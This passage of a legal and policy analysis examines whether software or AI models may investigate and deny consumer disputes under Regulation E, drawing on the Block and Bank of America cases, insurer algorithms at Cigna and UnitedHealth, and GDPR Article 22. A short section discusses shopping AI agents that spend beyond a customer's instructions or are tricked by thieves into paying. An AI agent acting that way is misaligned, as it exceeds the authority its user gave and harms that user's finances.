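The order requires Block to pay its customers between $75 million and $120 million, and to pay a $55 million penalty. The first cheques went out on June 8, 2026, according to ClaimDepot's *Cash App parent Block paying out $175 million in CFPB settlement*.

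### Does the investigator have to be a person?

Like the regulation, the act gives the duty to investigate to the "financial institution" and doesn't mention a human investigator. The Block order is more informative because the CFPB dealt with human contact and investigation separately. It required Block to offer "human voice communication" for at least 12 hours a day, but for disputes it required a "prompt, thorough, and reasonable investigation" without specifying who or what should conduct it. This contrast suggests that the CFPB didn't mean to require a human investigator. It is weak evidence about the law in general, though, because the order binds one company and the CFPB wasn't considering whether a capable model could investigate.

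Two sources offer some support for requiring human review. The U.S. Code's *§ 1693f. Error resolution* refers to a "good faith investigation" and a "reasonable basis for believing" that there was no error. Good faith and belief sound like human states of mind, and in 1978 Congress presumably pictured bank clerks. But courts routinely apply such words to companies, and a bank's managers could show good faith in how they built and tested a system. Benton and Sonbuchner advise banks to check that "employees reviewed" all the relevant information behind past denials. They assume that people do the work, but they were giving compliance advice, not interpreting the rule for automated systems.

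The need to gather evidence is a better reason to use a human investigator. The customer says that she didn't make the withdrawal, and the bank suspects that her son did. Somebody may have to phone her and ask who knew her PIN. An AI system could make that call, but the bank would have to test whether it can judge a customer's honesty as well as an experienced investigator.

Regulation E also covers errors that need no such judgment, such as bookkeeping mistakes and cash machines that pay out the wrong amount. If a customer reports that she asked for $600 and received $60, software can compare the machine's cash count with the total it should hold. That comparison may be most of a good investigation, and a person repeating it would add little. In *Yamasaki*, the Supreme Court similarly distinguished computing an overpayment from judging fault.

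Nothing in the act, the regulation, the commentary or the Block order settles whether a model could satisfy the rule by itself if it examined everything relevant, so a bank should treat the question as open. There is a reasonable argument that it could. Such a model would have to start investigating on an oral report, obtain the records and any outside evidence, read the customer's account, ask her about the gaps, decide whether the bank had proved its case, and write findings that match what it relied on. A fraud model that outputs a score of 0.97 does almost none of this. A language model that works through the whole file might, but a bank that used one for denials would be rejecting its customers' claims without knowing whether the law allows it to do so this way.

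### Step by step

The table applies these rules to each stage of a dispute. It is an interpretation and not an official list.

| Step | What software can do alone | What it can help staff do | When relying on it alone risks a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the report | Record the call and start the clock | Spot reports that arrive through the wrong channel | It waits for a form, a police report or an answer to a template |
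| Tracking deadlines | Calculate dates and send reminders | Identify disputes with longer limits | It applies the 90-day limit to a cash withdrawal |
| Provisional credit | Credit the account and notify the customer | Decide whether to hold back $50 | The credit omits interest, or the customer can't spend it |
| Gathering evidence | Retrieve and compare records | Summarise the customer's account and suggest what is missing | It stops at the payment data |
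| Paying the claim | Pay in full on a score | Check for a merchant refund first | It pays part of the claim and closes the case |
| Denying the claim | Unsettled, even if it examines all the evidence | Set out the evidence for and against | It denies on a score or a single fact |
| Explaining the denial | Insert dates, amounts and the notice of rights | Draft reasons from the file | The letter gives no real findings |
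| Sending documents | Send copies on request | Turn coded data into plain language | It leaves out something the bank relied on |
| Taking back the credit | Send the notice and block overdraft fees | Check that the notice matches what the bank does | It takes the money without notice |

The right to documents may be awkward for a bank that uses scores to deny claims, because handing over a score would show the customer that the bank had relied on a prediction. In the commentary's old example about magnetic tape, the bank must convert the data into readable form, perhaps by printing it and "explaining any codes". A customer whose claim was denied because of a score of 0.97 could reasonably ask for the score and an explanation of what it meant, though it isn't certain that a score counts as a document.

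Federal Reserve examiners have found that banks often fail at the routine steps, which look safest to automate. In Consumer Compliance Outlook's account of the 2024 examinations, some banks didn't start investigating after a phone call because staff thought they needed a written notice. Others gave provisional credit but didn't give customers full use of the money. Sonbuchner also describes banks that left out interest or promised in letters to follow one procedure for taking back a credit but followed another.

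Software caused some of these violations. Dispute-tracking systems produced letters that explained a denial with little more than "no error". Vendors sent notices of provisional credit late, and some banks used vendors' templates that lacked the required information. The article gives no counts, so we can't tell from it whether automated banks do better or worse than others. But a mistake in a template reaches every customer who gets that letter, and the examiners blamed weak oversight of vendors for many of the faulty denials. They recommend that experienced staff take a second look at disputes, but this isn't required.

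### What a bad denial can cost

A customer can sue within a year of a violation. Under the act's civil liability section, which FindLaw reproduces, she can recover her actual losses, an additional $100 to $1,000 in an individual case, and her legal costs.

A court can triple her actual losses in two situations. In the first, the bank didn't give provisional credit within ten business days and either failed to investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for believing there was no error. In the second, the bank "knowingly and willfully" rejected her claim when the evidence it had could not reasonably support rejecting it.

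Suppose the bank refuses the $600 claim the day after the call, based only on a score, and gives no credit. The statute's wording for the first situation seems to cover this. If the customer bears the first $50 of the theft herself but also pays $50 in overdraft fees, her loss is still $600, which triples to $1,800. A bank that gives everyone provisional credit on time can't fall into the first situation, which is a good reason to automate the credit. The second situation would still apply, but it may be hard to prove that a bank knowingly reached a bad conclusion if nobody there had read the file. The customer would probably have to show that managers knew the system was producing such results.

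The act also protects a bank that makes an unintentional error despite having procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. This protection might cover a software fault that went undetected despite careful testing. It would be a poor defence for a bank that chose to deny claims based on scores alone, since the system would be working as the bank intended.

These sums may not deter a bank much. Suppose a bank automatically denies 1,000 claims at 97% confidence, and 30 of the denials are wrong. If two of the 30 customers sue and each wins $1,800 plus the maximum $1,000 in additional damages, the bank pays $5,600 and some legal fees. Having staff review all 1,000 claims would have cost $40,000. A class action could be far more expensive, because it could recover every customer's actual losses. But the additional damages there can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the bank's net worth, whichever is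 less. If the system had wrongly denied 100,000 people, that would be at most $5 each.

### Fewer federal examiners

If few customers sue, compliance depends heavily on supervisors, and the CFPB is supervising much less than it used to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) reports that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases after changing its priorities. It has started one new case since then, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, and a plan to cut 67% of its workforce is in litigation. The CFPB told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority.

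The examinations that remain seem to be lighter. Gillison (2026), in *Exclusive-US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*, reports that the CFPB chose about 70 companies for 2026, half the usual number. More than half of the spring examinations went through an "expedited review", which means that supervisors saw minor problems at most. Gillison's anonymous sources said such reviews used to be rare and that examiners feared for their jobs if they were too thorough, though the companies may also have been behaving well.

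Banks also have less guidance on where the limits are. Berry (2026) reports in *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* that the CFPB removed supervisory reports and more than a decade of consumer guidance from its website. Such reports can show banks what examiners have treated as a violation, which helps when the rule's main test is whether an investigation was "reasonable".

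The law hasn't changed, and other authorities can enforce similar duties. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026) announces a $45 million settlement between Block and a coalition of 46 attorneys general. Block agreed to investigate fraud claims and reimburse unauthorised transactions as the law requires. It must also pay the compensation in the CFPB's order even if the federal government cancels that order, as it has done with some others. A bank that designs its dispute system around the CFPB's present caution takes a risk, because the states can act now and a future CFPB could be stricter.

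### When the customer's own AI made the payment

AI agents that shop for customers are creating a new kind of dispute while these questions remain unsettled. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle for $60, and it spends $600. The bank sees a payment made with the customer's own login. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

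The act's definition of an unauthorised transfer fits this case badly, and she may lose whether the agent counts as a person or a tool. The definition covers transfers made by a "person other than the consumer", but excludes those made by anyone she has given access to her account, until she tells the bank to stop allowing them. If the agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person, the exclusion would apply even though the agent ignored her instructions. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself.

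A customer has a better argument for a refund if a thief tricked her software agent into paying, because she never gave the thief access. The CFPB criticised Block for refusing refunds to customers whom fraudsters had tricked into giving up access to their accounts. Protecting a customer whose software was tricked would be a small extension of that position, but this is an inference from a settled case about deceived people.

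Banks are trying to settle the matter by contract. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describes new terms that make customers responsible for how their agents behave with their money. But the act limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, and an agreement with the bank can lower that limit but not raise it. The terms therefore matter only if the agent's payment was authorised, which is the point in dispute. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts altogether and that lawyers expect the disputes to end up in court.

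Such claims are a bad fit for a model trained on older disputes. The payment may come from the customer's usual device with the correct password, which used to suggest that she made it, so the model may label her claim false with high confidence. The bank can still pay her without investigating. To deny the claim properly, it may need to see what she told the agent, and those messages are probably on her phone or with the agent's developer. It can ask her for them, but it can't pause the investigation while it waits for her reply.

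## What happened when Bank of America let a filter deny claims?

From September 28, 2020, to June 8, 2021, Bank of America used an automated filter to deny reports that money had been stolen from prepaid debit cards, which it issued for 12 states to pay unemployment benefits. For part of that time, it also froze the accounts of cardholders who made these reports. Regulation E covered the cards, so the bank had to investigate the reports. Because the bank was distributing public benefits for the states, cardholders could also argue that it owed them due process.

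Most of the evidence comes from California, where the bank was the only issuer of these cards from 2011 until 2024. The state didn't pay for the service, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, and the bank instead earned transaction fees and other income from the cards.

### Before the filter

The CFPB's July 2022 consent order describes how the bank used to investigate claims. The bank could compare the location of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home and habits, check footage from its own cash machines, and contact the cardholder. The people now suing the bank don't dispute that this process complied with the law, according to the *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025).

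Then unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and fraud increased as more benefits were paid out. Some criminals claimed benefits they weren't entitled to, and others stole from genuine recipients' cards. The bank also suspected people of falsely reporting withdrawals as theft. A bank witness cited an estimate by California's State Auditor of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. The regulators didn't dispute that the problem was serious. The CFPB says in its press release on the case, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, that the surge in benefit claims "included a great deal of fraud".

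Reports of unauthorised withdrawals rose sharply over the summer. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume. It introduced the filter the same month.

### A rule about cash machines

The filter had three indicators, and the bank automatically denied any claim that met one of them. The lawsuit concerns Indicator 1, which covered disputed transactions that required a PIN. In practice, every report of an unauthorised withdrawal from a cash machine triggered it.

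A correct PIN doesn't rule out theft. Until July 2021, these cards had only a magnetic stripe, which a thief can copy with a hidden device. The bank had been putting more secure chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014. It says its contract with California didn't provide for chips, so it needed the state's permission to add them. Whoever was responsible for the lack of chips, the bank was automatically denying reports of a kind of theft to which its cards were especially vulnerable.

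Indicator 1 also produced the same result for every cash withdrawal, so it couldn't separate honest claims from false ones. It had no confidence threshold that the bank could have raised to protect honest cardholders. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 claims about cash withdrawals were false, an invented figure that is generous to the bank. The rule would be right 90% of the time but would still deny all 100 honest claims. At the dispute desk's usual costs, those denials would do $200,000 of harm, while reviewing all 1,000 claims would cost $60,000.

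The bank could reply that it couldn't hire enough reviewers at a reasonable price. The filter would then be the better option by the desk's arithmetic, because denying all 1,000 claims would do $200,000 of harm, while paying them would cost $270,000. Regulation E still rules out that choice.

The bank also had better options than denying everyone. Software can compare the location of a withdrawal with a cardholder's usual locations, as the bank's investigators had been doing. Lindsay McClure, one of the people suing, was about 127 miles from the machine where someone withdrew $1,003 from her account. She told the bank that the machine was more than 100 miles from where she lived and usually used her card, but the bank denied her claim one business day later. A location check wouldn't have settled every case, since a cardholder can lend her card to someone in another city, but it could have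 helped the bank decide which claims to investigate first.

### How many denials, and how many were wrong?

The CFPB found that the bank denied about 188,000 reports from more than 100,000 cardholders based on the filter alone. The order's definitions describe these cardholders as incorrectly denied. But the CFPB doesn't explain in the order how it established this or state how many other denials were correct, so these figures aren't enough to calculate the filter's error rate.

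The bank also applied the filter to old claims. In California, it reversed credits on more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid. In each case, the filter's result contradicted the investigation's finding. A bank testing a new model would normally respond to so many disagreements by rechecking a sample by hand. Bank of America instead took the money back, and until at least December 2021 it corrected these reversals only if the cardholder asked.

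In July 2020, for example, Kuang Ting Chong reported a $1,000 withdrawal, about twice his typical amount, from a city where he didn't usually use his card. The bank investigated and told him on September 2 that his credit was permanent. On September 28 it froze his account for six days, and on October 4 it took back the $1,000. This left him with a negative balance, so new benefit payments went towards the debt the bank had created. He sued in November, and the bank repaid him in December after what it called an additional review.

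Bank of America reversed its decisions on the claims of all nine people leading the lawsuit once it looked again. They got their stolen money back between 56 and 164 days after reporting the theft. Lawyers choose lead plaintiffs partly because they have strong cases, so these nine cases can't show how often the filter was wrong.

### Frozen benefits

Someone whose claim triggered the filter could lose much more than the disputed money. When the bank froze an account, the cardholder couldn't use what was left in it, and the bank wouldn't accept new benefit payments. The CFPB found that some people couldn't access their benefits for months, and that some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

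Cardholders in California generally had to verify their identity with the state's Employment Development Department to unfreeze an account. The bank believed the department was better placed to check identities. But in July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1% of incoming calls. The bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer but didn't tell it about the filter in advance. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

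An identity check was also the wrong test for many of these disputes. It can detect a criminal collecting benefits in someone else's name, but it can't show who made a withdrawal. A cardholder who had lied about a withdrawal would easily pass the check, and an honest one could pass it and still be unable to rebut the denial.

The denial letter told the cardholder that the account or the claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity". That is true of any account a thief has stolen from, so she couldn't tell whether the bank thought she was the victim or the criminal. The letter said she could ask the bank to reopen the claim, but between September and December 2020, callers to the division that took claims waited over an hour on average.

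In March 2021, the bank switched from freezing accounts to blocking cards. A blocked card was still unusable, but the cardholder could now verify her identity with the bank itself. The bank kept using the filter to deny claims until June.

### Penalties and redress

In July 2022, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court has ruled on them.

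The CFPB treated the bank's 188,000 denials as a failure to investigate under Regulation E. It challenged the account freezes under a general ban on unfair practices, which covers practices that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. It called the credit reversals abusive because cardholders couldn't protect themselves when the bank reopened cases it had already decided.

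The bank also had to compensate people for the stolen money and for the harm of losing access to their accounts. Anyone whose losses exceeded the standard payment could submit evidence to an independent administrator. CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022) puts the harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### "Considering" the filter and relying on it "solely"

A federal judge had already stopped the bank from using the filter in California. The *Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) barred the bank from "considering the results" of the filter when it investigated or resolved a claim. The injunction was temporary, and the two sides negotiated its wording. The CFPB's order a year later banned only denials based "solely" on an automated fraud filter.

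| | June 2021 injunction | July 2022 CFPB order |
|---|---|---|
| Cards covered | California's | Unemployment cards in all the bank's state programmes |
| Tools covered | The bank's original filter | Any automated fraud filter |
| Using the result to decide a claim | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the only basis |
| Using the result to freeze an account | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the only basis |
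| End date | June 2024, when California ended its contract | July 2027 at the earliest, unless the CFPB ends it sooner |

The CFPB's order allows the bank to use a filter to flag suspicious claims or assign them to experienced staff, and to count the filter's result as one piece of evidence. The injunction would probably have prohibited even sending a claim to a fraud specialist because of the original filter's result. But it didn't mention other software, so the bank could have used a different model as long as it still investigated each claim.

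Investigators lost almost no information from the ban on all use of Indicator 1, since its result showed only that the claim involved a cash withdrawal. A similar ban on a good model could do harm. If investigators couldn't see which of 1,000 claims a well-tested model rated 97% likely to be false, they might spend as long on the easy claims as on the hard ones.

The word "solely" is weak because a bank can easily add another basis for its decision. If a reviewer sees that the filter recommends denying a claim, glances at the cardholder's address and agrees, the filter is no longer the only basis for the denial, though it may have determined the outcome. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect such reviews. The injunction would have prevented this one by keeping the filter's answer out of the investigation.

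Another clause in the CFPB's order protects cardholders more by requiring the bank to "reasonably consider all information relevant" to a claim, including information in its own records. The reviewer who only glanced at an address would not meet that requirement, whatever the filter recommended.

Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC ended its order in June 2026.

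### The class action

Cardholders began suing in November 2020, and a panel of judges moved the cases to a federal court in San Diego. Atkins (2023) reports in *BofA Can't Ax MDL Over Calif. COVID Relief Fraud Issues* that the judge then in charge permanently dismissed only three of the 14 claims in May 2023. In June 2025, Judge Gonzalo Curiel certified five classes, which allowed the lead plaintiffs to represent everyone in a similar position. The classes include more than 100,000 Californians who reported unauthorised withdrawals from cash machines.

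The bank then asked for summary judgment. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports that Judge Curiel denied most of the request in a 105-page ruling on August 18, 2026. The claims going to trial include violations of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and of due process, along with negligence and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to look after someone's money in that person's interest).

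The classes can also seek triple damages, and punitive damages for conduct that was malicious or oppressive. Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an account by one of the law firms suing the bank, quotes the judge as finding "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the filter, which leaves that question for trial.

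No trial, settlement or appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The bank faces a similar lawsuit in Nevada, where a judge let most of the claims proceed in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

### The bank's defence

The bank told the court that it was dealing with "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history". It also says that no fraud strategy can be perfect, and that it had to balance protecting honest customers against stopping criminals. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a bank to make no mistakes, but a less convincing defence of Indicator 1, because a rule that denies every claim of a certain type gives no protection to honest people who make those claims.

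The repayment argument could matter more for the size of any award. The bank says it has now repaid every class member's claim in full, leaving no actual damages for the court to triple. Suppose a thief took $1,000 and the bank returned it 143 days later, after the cardholder had paid $60 in late fees. Tripling her damages gives $3,000 if they are the money she went without, but $180 if they are only the late fees. Using the smaller figure would let a bank deny claims automatically and then avoid most of the penalty by repaying the people who sued. But the larger figure would give a cardholder who waited five months the same award as one who never got her money back.

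The bank also argues that the classes include criminals, and American Banker quotes its complaint about an "inability to distinguish between legitimate cardholders and criminal fraudsters". *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the bank asked the judge to break up several of the classes because of new evidence of benefits fraud. The concern is reasonable, since a class-wide award could pay people who invented their claims, but it also undermines the bank's case for the filter. If the bank still can't tell the two groups apart after years of litigation, it could hardly have done so within one business day by checking whether a claim involved a cash machine. The law also requires the bank to pay a cardholder when it can't show that she authorised a withdrawal.

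Finally, the bank argues that due process doesn't apply to it because it is a private company. The cardholders reply that it acted for the state when it held and distributed public benefits. If they are right, the freezes look hard to defend. Eldridge at least received reasons and a chance to reply before his disability benefits stopped, while some cardholders learned of a freeze only when a shop declined their card. The bank could argue that a warning would have let criminals empty the accounts, which might justify a freeze of a few days while it checked. The freeze on Candace Koole's account would be much harder to justify, since it lasted 77 days after she reported that someone had stolen $8,760 from her.

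### Could a better model have been lawful?

Even if the cardholders won completely, the case wouldn't settle when automated triage can replace required human review. The CFPB objected that the bank denied claims "without any further investigation" and without considering other relevant information. A model that compared locations, reviewed the footage and considered the cardholder's explanation would do much of what the bank's investigators did before September 2020. Nobody in this case has asked a judge to rule on such a model.

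The consent order's wording doesn't settle it either. The order forbids denials based solely on "an automated fraud filter" but doesn't define that phrase, except where it refers to the bank's original filter. The bank could argue that software that examines all the evidence conducts an investigation and so isn't a filter. The CFPB could reply that any automated system for rejecting suspicious claims is a filter, however much evidence it examines. The order doesn't bind other banks, though they can expect regulators to cite it.

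The case also provides little evidence of how accurate such a model would have to be. The bank never defended the filter by showing that it was right 97% of the time, and the public record contains no test of it against carefully investigated claims. Before taking back the money it had already paid on 11,000 claims, the bank could have made a good start on such a test by using those claims to check the filter.

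## Do other laws give a right to a human decision?

Regulation E requires a bank to investigate before it denies a claim, but doesn't specify whether a person must do it. Several health insurance laws do require a doctor or other clinician to review a request before the insurer refuses it. European data protection law covers many more kinds of decision, but it also lets companies automate more of them.

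### Refusing care on medical grounds

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled people. When an insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request as not medically necessary, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a clinician to review the request before the insurer issues its decision. FindLaw's *Organization determinations* (2025) adds that the clinician needs suitable expertise, knowledge of Medicare's criteria and an unrestricted licence. The requirement doesn't apply to approvals, so an insurer could let software approve requests without human review.

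The decision must also be based on the individual patient's circumstances. According to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, it must take into account factors including the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but can't stop paying because of that prediction alone. An insurer would break the rule if it used an algorithm that relied on a large data set instead of the patient's own records, even if the algorithm were right about 97% of patients. A language model that read the whole file might satisfy the evidence requirement, but a clinician would still have to review any refusal.

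California goes further in SB 1120, a 2024 law also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. It forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issues can make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban on delay is unusual because it could apply to a model that never denies requests but holds up doubtful ones.

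Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, seldom requires approval in advance. It made fewer than 400,000 such decisions in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of advance approval in six states through the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Again, a licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay.

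CMS pays these companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company tends to earn more when its clinicians refuse more. This makes a clinician's signature weaker protection than it would be if the company's pay didn't depend on the decision.

### How Cigna's doctors refused claims in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed its refusals but allegedly did almost nothing else. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system marks a claim for denial if the test or treatment isn't on a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that the doctors used this method to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50.

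An insurer would want such a system because proper reviews are expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims for a $150 test, and 300 of the tests were unnecessary. Reviewing every claim at $200 would cost $200,000 and save $45,000, so paying them all would be cheaper. But if a list picks out 300 claims and a doctor signs each refusal in 1.2 seconds, the insurer saves the same $45,000 with six minutes of work. It saves that much even if 60 of the refusals are wrong, unless those patients appeal.

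Cigna's own figures for a test of the nervous system follow the same pattern. In 2014 it was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. It added the test, although its presentation acknowledged that patients might face higher costs. Patients, including some who didn't need the test, had been protected from refusals because a real review was expensive, and signing refusals in batches removed that protection.

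Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's development, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that lower costs benefit everyone. Cigna told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said that reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. In its response to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a machine-learning model and has no confidence score, but a law that reserves refusals for clinicians applies to simple systems as well as sophisticated ones.

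The patients' employer health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its medical directors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Drozd wrote that a plan that requires a medical director's decision doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the alleged conduct would violate an older California law that lets only clinicians refuse care on medical grounds, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

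The judge was assuming that the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he allowed them to amend it. Three of the six patients also couldn't pursue their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system hadn't handled their requests.

The ruling also bears on whether customers should be able to give up human review for a lower price. Federal law usually overrides state rules on employer health plans, but not state laws that regulate insurance. Judge Drozd found that California's law qualified for that exception because it limits what insurers can sell. Californians can no longer choose a cheaper plan that lets software decide what is medically necessary. By the dispute desk's calculation, in contrast, a review is worth skipping whenever it costs more than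 the harm it prevents.

The case is still at an early stage. In August 2026, Cigna and the two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, asked the judge for more time in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposal, the plaintiffs would have until October 29, 2026, to ask to represent other patients, and the two sides would finish arguing about that request in March 2027. The earlier schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

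### UnitedHealth and the promise in its documents

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns another way to weaken human review. The model estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

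Potter also reports that in 2023 naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the model, set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. According to Potter, staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. A clinician under that target could spend an hour on a patient's file and still have no real freedom to disagree with the model. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes these decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson calls the model a guide to the help a patient may need and says decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

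The patients also argued that it was unreasonable to use such a model. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed those claims because a judge would have had to evaluate how insurers make decisions, which federal Medicare rules already govern. That left the contract claims, which rest on UnitedHealth's written promise that clinicians would decide. (The 90% error rate that the patients allege counts only denials that someone appealed.)

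An insurer could respond by rewriting its documents to mention AI, which might defeat similar contract claims in the future. The insurer would still have to obey the Medicare rule on clinician review, but patients might then have to rely on regulators to enforce that rule.

This case has moved slowly too. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records showing whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports that similar claims in Kentucky against Humana, another insurer, also survived because they concern what the contract allows.

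### When a score is already the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than health care. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general ban, so a company can violate it even if nobody objects.

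The ban has three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. High accuracy isn't an exception, so a lender whose model is right 99.9% of the time still needs one of the three.

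A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person announce the result. The Court of Justice addressed this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score predicting how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

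The Court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender how the score worked, but the lender wouldn't know, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it. The ruling closes that gap by making the agency responsible for its score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can get an explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach a result, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

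Suppose a German bank buys fraud scores from a vendor and refuses nearly every refund claim that the vendor rates 97% likely to be false. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the vendor may be making those decisions, even though a bank employee signs each letter. But if the model is right 97% of the time, careful investigators would also refuse nearly all of those claims, so the refusal rate alone can't show whether employees investigated or just followed the score. The bank would have to show that its employees examined the evidence and could have decided otherwise.

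In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The contract exception currently requires an automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract, and on a strict reading, automation is hardly necessary when an employee could do the same job. The proposed text would let a company rely on the exception even then. For many customers, the protection would be the chance to involve a person after the decision.

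The United Kingdom has already moved in that direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act lifts the general ban on automating significant decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. As far as data protection law is concerned, a British bank can therefore let a model refuse a customer and offer her human intervention afterwards. That suits a customer who can wait, but Michigan's experience suggests that many people never contest the decision.

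### Oversight as a design requirement

California's privacy regulator finished rules on automated decisions in 2025, and companies already using such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules apply when software replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs, education or health care. People can generally opt out of the automated decision, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to change the result.

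These rules also contain something close to an accuracy exception. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out from a tool it uses only to assess candidates for a job or a course, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. The rules don't state how well a tool has to work, so a business and a rejected candidate could easily disagree about whether the exception applies. Most disputes over bank payments would fall outside the rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

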